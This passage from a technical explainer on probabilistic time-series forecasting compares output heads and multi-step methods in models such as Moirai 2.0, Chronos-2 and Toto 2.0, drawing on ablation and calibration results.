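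The Moirai 2.0 experiments are a cleaner test because Liu and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They scored each version on GIFT-Eval relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Change | Absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| New training data, same mixture output | 0.929 → 0.850 | 0.647 → 0.580 |
| Quantile loss instead of the mixture's likelihood | 0.850 → 0.744 | 0.580 → 0.553 |
| New method for forecasting many steps ahead | 0.744 → 0.736 | 0.553 → 0.533 |

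Switching to quantiles cut the absolute error by 12% but the CRPS by only 5%, and the new data cut the CRPS by twice as much. A better-shaped distribution would mainly improve the CRPS, so most of the gain probably came from steadier training and from optimising the median directly. The comparison also slightly favours quantiles, because GIFT-Eval approximates the CRPS with an average pinball loss, which is nearly the loss the new version minimises.

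*Beyond Accuracy* found no such gap in calibration. Quantile, Student-t and mixture heads trained on the same five pretrained networks had very similar calibration errors on all six data sets, which included glucose and heart-rate readings. The Gaussian heads were the exception because they were under-confident. The Student-t head matched the quantile head while outputting three numbers per reading. But the study measured calibration only at levels from 10% to 90%, and it aggregated or removed sparse series, so it didn't test the far tails or series with many zeros.

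A flexible output doesn't guarantee that a network will forecast spikes. Early in training, the binned-output network in *Baguan-TS* predicted smooth curves and missed periodic spikes, even when its input contained identical ones. Training it to also find and copy matching segments fixed this without changing the bins.

### Paths over several steps

A forecast of a total needs whole simulated paths, not only a distribution for each step. If the readings over the next 24 hours are independent standard normals, the 90% quantile of their sum is 6.3, but the 24 hourly 90% quantiles add up to 30.8. A forecaster can draw these paths step by step from a Student-t or hurdle head. If the head outputs only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, a fifth of the draws should fall outside that range, where the forecaster has to assume a distribution.

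Moirai 2.0 extends its forecasts without random sampling by feeding each of its nine quantiles back as a possible next value, forecasting nine quantiles from each, and reducing the resulting 81 values to nine. Each round loses the tails. For a random walk with standard normal steps, the 90% quantile after two steps should be 1.81, but combining the nine deciles of each step gives 1.37. Consistent with this, *Beyond Accuracy* found that the method produced overconfident long-range forecasts, with interval coverage often more than 15 percentage points too low when the model forecast only 16 or 32 steps at a time. Randomly sampled paths were better calibrated, even when drawn from quantile heads with linear interpolation.

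Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 can forecast hundreds of steps in one pass, so errors don't build up in this way. But they still output separate quantiles for each step, so an operator who needs the distribution of a daily total has to model the dependence between steps.
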